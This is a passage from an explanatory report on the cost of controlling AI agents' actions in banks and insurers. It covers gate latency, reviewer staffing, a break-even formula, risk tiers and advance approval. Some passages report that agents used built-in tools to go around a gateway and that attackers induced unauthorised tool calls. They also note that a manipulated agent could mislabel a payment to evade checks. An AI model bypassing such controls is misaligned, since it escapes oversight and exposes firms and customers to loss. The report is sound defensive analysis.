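| Policy check in the cloud | 1,000 requests, without network travel time | 53 ms median |
| The same policy check on a local machine | 1,000 requests | 174 ms median |
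| Classification by a small language model | Qwen2.5-7B | 358 ms |

The local policy check was slow because it ran as a separate Python process. The cloud figure excludes network round-trip time, so the gap between the two would be smaller in practice. Two other models took 332 and 556 milliseconds to classify a call.

Uchibeke says a typical tool call takes 200 milliseconds to several seconds. A model often needs several seconds to write a reply. An agent that makes 20 tool calls in one task would wait about one extra second in total for cloud checks, or seven seconds if a model classified every call. In *Persona—Execution Separation*, Xi (2026) tested a governed connection between the part of an agent that users talk to and the part that acts. The connection took less than 0.2 per cent of total running time, both on a pilot platform for financial institutions and in a test with coding agents.

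Human review is much slower. A six-minute review takes as long as 6,800 of the cloud checks, and the request may already have waited hours for a reviewer to become available.

Rules can compare a payment with a limit in microseconds, but they often miss dangerous requests that break no written rule. Son tested the gateway on 101 requests, 37 of them dangerous, and scored it with F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a system catches every dangerous request and refuses no harmless one. The full gateway scored 0.79, but without the model it scored 0.36.

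### Where the 70 to 75 per cent figure comes from

Pan writes in The Business Times that McKinsey "found" that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* attributes the same figure to a later McKinsey report on financial crime.

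The original is McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), an article for business leaders. According to the article, tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, "frequently" make up 20 to 25 per cent of these costs, and human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 per cent. McKinsey bases these figures on its "experience so far" and gives no sample, number of banks or method of calculation, so they are a consultancy's estimate, not a survey result.

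The estimate also excludes costs that McKinsey counts as fixed, including cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. It applies to customer service, and McKinsey notes that tasks such as writing code use far more tokens. McKinsey does not separate reviews that can stop an action from quality checks done afterwards, so the figure is not the cost of gating alone.

If the estimate is roughly right, halving the model bill would cut variable costs by 10 to 12.5 per cent, while halving spending on human oversight would cut them by 35 to 37.5 per cent. McKinsey therefore recommends redesigning work so that fewer cases need a person. The balance could shift if agents use more tokens. Bautzer reports in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* that McKinsey expects token spending could reach 20 per cent of banks' total labour costs.

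Automation can save money even when oversight makes up a large share of the remaining cost. In McKinsey's illustrative account-opening process, agents reduce the total cost per customer from $50–$150 to $10–$30, with two to four teams of people still providing oversight.

### Fifty reviewer-hours a day

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not data from a real insurer. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions a day, the gateway escalates 5 per cent of them, and each review takes six minutes. The 500 reviews then take 50 reviewer-hours a day. The table is also based on the assumption that each reviewer can spend six hours a day on reviews and costs $60 an hour.

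| Share escalated | Reviews a day | Reviewer-hours a day | Reviewers needed | Cost spread over all 10,000 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 2 | $0.06 each |
| 5% | 500 | 50 | 9 | $0.30 each |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 17 | $0.60 each |
| 20% | 2,000 | 200 | 34 | $1.20 each |

McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. At that rate, the insurer would need 17 to 34 reviewers. The comparison is rough because one run can contain several actions.

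Daily averages also hide the backlog that a surge in claims can create. Nine reviewers can provide 54 hours of review a day, four more than the insurer needs at the 5 per cent rate. If a storm doubles the number of claims for three days, the team falls 46 hours behind each day, or 138 hours in all. At four spare hours a day, it would need about 35 ordinary days to catch up. The insurer could tell reviewers to spend three minutes on each case instead of six, but hurried reviewers are likely to miss more bad requests.

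### Costs outside the latency tables

Engineers have to connect a gate to every tool before it can work. The lender with the customer-identification system had to change, retest and revalidate all its tools because their logs lacked a case identifier. *aiAuthZ* reports that when the built-in shell, file and web tools in two agent products stayed on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A firm therefore has to find and disable such tools in each product, and keep checking that they stay disabled.

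Published prices for gating are hard to find. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a design for approving actions in advance, advises buyers to count the costs of review labour, integration, incident handling and auditing, but does not measure them.

Someone also has to maintain the rules. The Open Agent Passport comes with 21 sets of rules, which Uchibeke says people must write and update by hand. McKinsey says that agents in production often need changes every couple of days. Xi argues that if a firm strictly governs an agent as a single system, it must revalidate all the agent's actions after each edit to its instructions or tone. Xi proposes keeping the text that people edit often separate from the software that acts. None of the three estimates how many staff hours this work takes.

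Storage is cheap by comparison. Son's audit records take roughly 140 bytes each, or about four megabytes for 30,000, because they contain hashes instead of full arguments. At 10,000 actions a day, that comes to half a gigabyte a year. Fuller records could take up to about 400 gigabytes a year, based on Rhodes and Kang's figures for a compressed trace and its stored inputs. That still fits on one ordinary disk, though photographs would add much more. Protecting and searching the records costs more than the disk. Son estimates that saving each record permanently before the action proceeds would add about one millisecond.

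Holding legitimate actions by mistake could be far more expensive. In a test based on a simulated bank, *aiAuthZ* blocked all seven tool calls that attackers induced, but also blocked one legitimate payment to a first-time recipient. An insurer pays many claimants for the first time, so a rule that treats new payees as suspicious could hold many of its ordinary payments.

Other work has to be repeated because something changed while it was waiting. Bhadane and colleagues' scripted cases suggest that tracking only the relevant inputs avoids much of this repetition, but they can't be used to predict the cost at a working insurer.

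Staff must also investigate mismatches between authorised actions and the bank's ledger. The invented day of 1,000 payouts left four mismatches to explain. At the same rate, 10,000 payouts a day would leave 40. If each took half an hour, the insurer would need another 20 staff-hours a day. A rate measured at a firm using agents would be much more useful, but the published tests of reconciliation used planted errors.

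Outages add to the backlog too. If the 10,000 actions arrive evenly around the clock, a gate that fails closed holds up about 417 for every hour it is down. Son's gateway refuses every tool call when its model is unavailable, so adding the model creates another way for all work to stop. A hospital also has to staff and rehearse its emergency override.

### A break-even rule

For one class of actions, a gate saves more than it costs if:

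`p × L × s > c + (1 − p) × f × h`

The left side is the average loss the gate prevents per action. The right side is the cost of running the gate, plus the average cost of holding good actions by mistake. The table uses assumed values to compare two ways to gate payouts of $4,800.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fixed rules | A person reviews every payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that a proposed payout is bad | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
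| L | Loss if a bad payout goes through | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| s | Share of bad payouts the gate stops | 50% | 60% |
| c | Running cost per payout | $0.05 | $6.00 |
| f | Share of good payouts wrongly held | 1% | 1% |
| h | Cost of each false hold | $20 | $20 |
| | **Loss prevented per payout** | **$2.40** | **$2.88** |
| | **Total cost per payout** | **$0.25** | **$6.20** |

The fixed rules prevent losses worth nearly ten times their cost. Human review of every payout costs more than twice what it saves, and would break even if about 1 payout in 465 were bad or if the loss from a bad payout were about $10,300. An insurer that accepted these numbers could reserve human review for payouts above $10,300.

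The benefit of a second gate comes only from stopping bad payouts that the first one misses. If fixed rules already stop half of all bad payouts, a reviewer sees 1 bad payout in 2,000, and each review prevents at most $1.44 of losses on average. It prevents less if the remaining bad payouts are harder to recognise.

Uchibeke's payment benchmark offers one way to estimate *p*. Every request in it was hostile, and without a gate, 0.18 per cent of evaluations ended in an unpermitted transfer. If one request in 100 at the insurer were hostile, the rate would be about 0.0018 per cent. A gate that stopped every such transfer would prevent about nine cents of losses per $4,800 payout.

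Nine cents is less than the 25-cent cost of the fixed rules, most of which comes from false holds. To break even, those rules could wrongly hold at most about 1 good payout in 530. This calculation omits honest mistakes, which could easily outnumber attacks, but it shows why an insurer needs to test a gate on its normal claims.

Other professions would put different values into the formula. For an urgent antibiotic order, *h* can be as large as *L*. For a legal brief, *c* is high but the number of actions is low. Suppose checking a brief's citations takes three hours at $300 an hour and catches 80 per cent of serious errors, and the loss from an error is $60,000, the total of the fines in the Illinois case. Ignoring false holds, the $900 check breaks even if 1 brief in 53 contains such an error. Lawyers have a duty to make reasonable inquiries, and stockbrokers must keep the checks in the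 market access rule, even when the calculation doesn't justify the expense.

### Rare and very large losses

The rule is much less useful when a loss is rare and enormous, because nobody can estimate *p* well enough. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day for a year without a loss on the scale of Knight Capital's $460 million. If the 3.65 million actions are independent, the chance of such a loss could still be as high as 1 in 1.2 million per action, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the expected loss is $378 per action. The true figure could also be close to zero, so the firm can't tell from a year without such a loss whether to spend a cent or $300 on each check.

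Losses that come in bursts make the estimate even less reliable. In Uchibeke's benchmark, a sample that missed two particular sessions out of the 790 would have shown about half the true rate.

One loss of $460 million also counts the same in an average as ten million losses of $46. A firm can budget for the small losses, but the large one may put it out of business. For actions that could cause such a loss, the firm should set hard limits on total payments or open orders based on the most it could survive losing, however unlikely the failure seems. Those limits need to be enforced outside the agent's own software, since a faulty program can repeat an action thousands of times.

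The formula can also leave out harm to other people. A claimant who waits a week for repair money is harmed, and so is a patient whose prescription the gate blocks, but that harm may never appear in the firm's accounts. The firm has to include it in *h* deliberately.

### Tiers by value and reversibility

The cheapest way to reduce human review is to sort actions before they reach a person. In The Business Times, Pan proposes sorting them by effect on the customer, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. An insurer could start with two of these criteria.

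| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Small possible loss** | Record the action and check a sample, as with an internal file note | Apply fixed rules and a total limit, as with a $200 payout |
| **Large possible loss** | Apply fixed rules and delay the final effect, as with a change to a supplier's payment details | Require a release artifact and a person's approval, as with an $80,000 payout to a new account |

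The main risk is putting an action in the wrong tier. For example, a change to payment details is easy to reverse only until the first payment goes out. Wang points out that even reading data can disclose it or trigger hidden effects in another service, so a "read-only" label shouldn't exempt a tool from checks. The gateway should assign the tier based on the exact action, because if the agent supplies the label, a manipulated agent can call a payment an internal update.

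### Standing limits and samples

A standing limit lets one approval cover many small actions. Bautzer reports that in a McKinsey survey of bank customers, 72 per cent of those who used AI said they would let a bank's agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap the amount it could approve on its own at $500.

A standing limit lacks the main advantage of a release artifact, which is that someone has approved the exact payment. It also needs a cap on total spending. The example passport in Uchibeke's specification allows up to $5,000 per payment, $25,000 a day and 60 calls a minute. Without the daily cap, an agent could spend $300,000 in one minute without breaking the per-payment limit. With the cap, it would have to stop after five payments of $5,000, provided some component keeps the running total. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved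 problems in authorising agents.

Sampling saves staff time by checking only some actions, and it finds repeated faults much better than isolated ones. If the insurer examines a random 1 per cent of its payouts, it has a 1 per cent chance of selecting a given fraudulent claim. If a software fault affects 300 payouts, the chance of selecting at least one of them is about 95 per cent, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. The reviewer still has to recognise the error, and the review comes too late to prevent the first losses unless the gateway holds the sampled payouts.

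According to ANI, McKinsey says banks could cut agent costs by more than half with a set of measures that includes sampling, cheaper models and less duplicate work, but this figure does not isolate the saving from sampling. McKinsey also warns that reducing checks in regulated work is a compliance decision as well as an efficiency one. According to the same report, the least consistent systems gave a different answer in roughly one in four repeat runs on the same input. With such a system, a correct answer in the sample is weaker evidence that the next one will be correct.

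### ZeroGate and approvals prepared in advance

A firm can also approve an action in advance, when nobody is waiting for the approval. In Wang's design, an approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact action. When the agent later tries to act, the gate rebuilds the action from the outgoing request and compares it with the pass. It then marks the pass as used and writes a receipt, both in one local database transaction.

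Wang tested this in September 2026 with 4,800 small file uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Half used passes prepared in advance, and for the other half the software requested each pass only when it was ready to upload. All the uploads succeeded, and the stored files matched the approved content. The final step in the table runs from when a worker picks up the action until the gate allows it, and at least 95 per cent of uploads completed it within the time shown.

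| Uploads in progress at once | Final step, pass requested on the spot | Final step, pass prepared | Average total time, on the spot | Average total time, prepared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Preparing passes in advance shortened the final step but lengthened the whole process in every condition. The software prepared a full batch of 160 passes before it started uploading, so most passes waited. In one recorded case, approval took 7 milliseconds, the pass then sat unused for most of 1,162 milliseconds, and the final check took another 7. With 32 simultaneous uploads, the final step was faster partly because there was less competition for the approval service at the moment of action.

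Advance approval therefore helps only if the action would have had to wait anyway. Suppose the insurer sends its payments at 6 p.m. An adjuster can review the exact payouts in the afternoon, so the gateway only has to run a short check at six. An agent negotiating with a claimant can't prepare a pass in advance because it doesn't yet know the amount. Wang's approval service applied fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't measure how much time advance approval would save with human reviewers.

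Every change to an action requires a new pass, and work on an unused pass is wasted. The test contained no abandoned actions, so it doesn't measure this waste. An earlier approval also has more time to go stale. The gate compares the pass with its own saved copy of the rules and facts, and both can be out of date. In a separate test with 1,360 requests that should have failed, a version without checks for outdated information let 240 through. Wang wrote the underlying scenarios, so the count shows the checks matter but isn't an estimate of how often approvals go stale in practice.

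A system with several gates needs a shared record of used passes, and checking that record brings back some of the delay that preparation was meant to remove.

### The dispute over lighter controls

Pan argues in The Business Times that asking people to approve too many actions can cancel the benefit of automation. For example, an agent that assembles documents within narrow permissions may need no approval. Pan's employer, MongoDB, sells software to firms that build agents, so it may gain if banks automate more. McKinsey similarly advises reducing exceptions and simplifying reviews. Even Wang, who designs gates, accepts that a buyer may reasonably rely on the controls already in its software instead of adding a separate gate.

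On the other side, Uchibeke argues that choosing a safer model still leaves some failures for another control to catch. *aiAuthZ* supports this: it tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. A very light check may also provide little protection. In Wang's tests, a check of only the type of operation and the resource let through 1,300 of the 1,360 bad requests, because most of them differed from a valid request in some other detail. Both Uchibeke and Wang work for companies that develop such controls. Bautzer reports that most banks are stricter still and block outside AI agents from authorising any transactions.

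Pan mainly wants fewer human approvals, while Uchibeke wants software to check every tool call. A bank can do both, since a software check usually takes milliseconds and a human review takes minutes. There is therefore a strong case for checking every payment against fixed rules wherever false holds are rare, but a weak one for sending every payment to a person, because of the staff required and because tired reviewers miss so much.

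The harder cases are actions of moderate value that are difficult to undo and that fixed rules can't judge, such as a $4,800 payout based on a possibly false invoice. Pan accepts that a human check may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if it rarely changes anything, and says that banks need evidence of where reviewers catch serious problems. An insurer that stops reviewing every claim of a certain type can collect some of that evidence by still sending a random 2 per cent to an adjuster before payment. At 1,000 claims a day, she would review 20, which takes two hours at six minutes each. If she starts finding more bad claims, the insurer can restore full review before paying the next batch.
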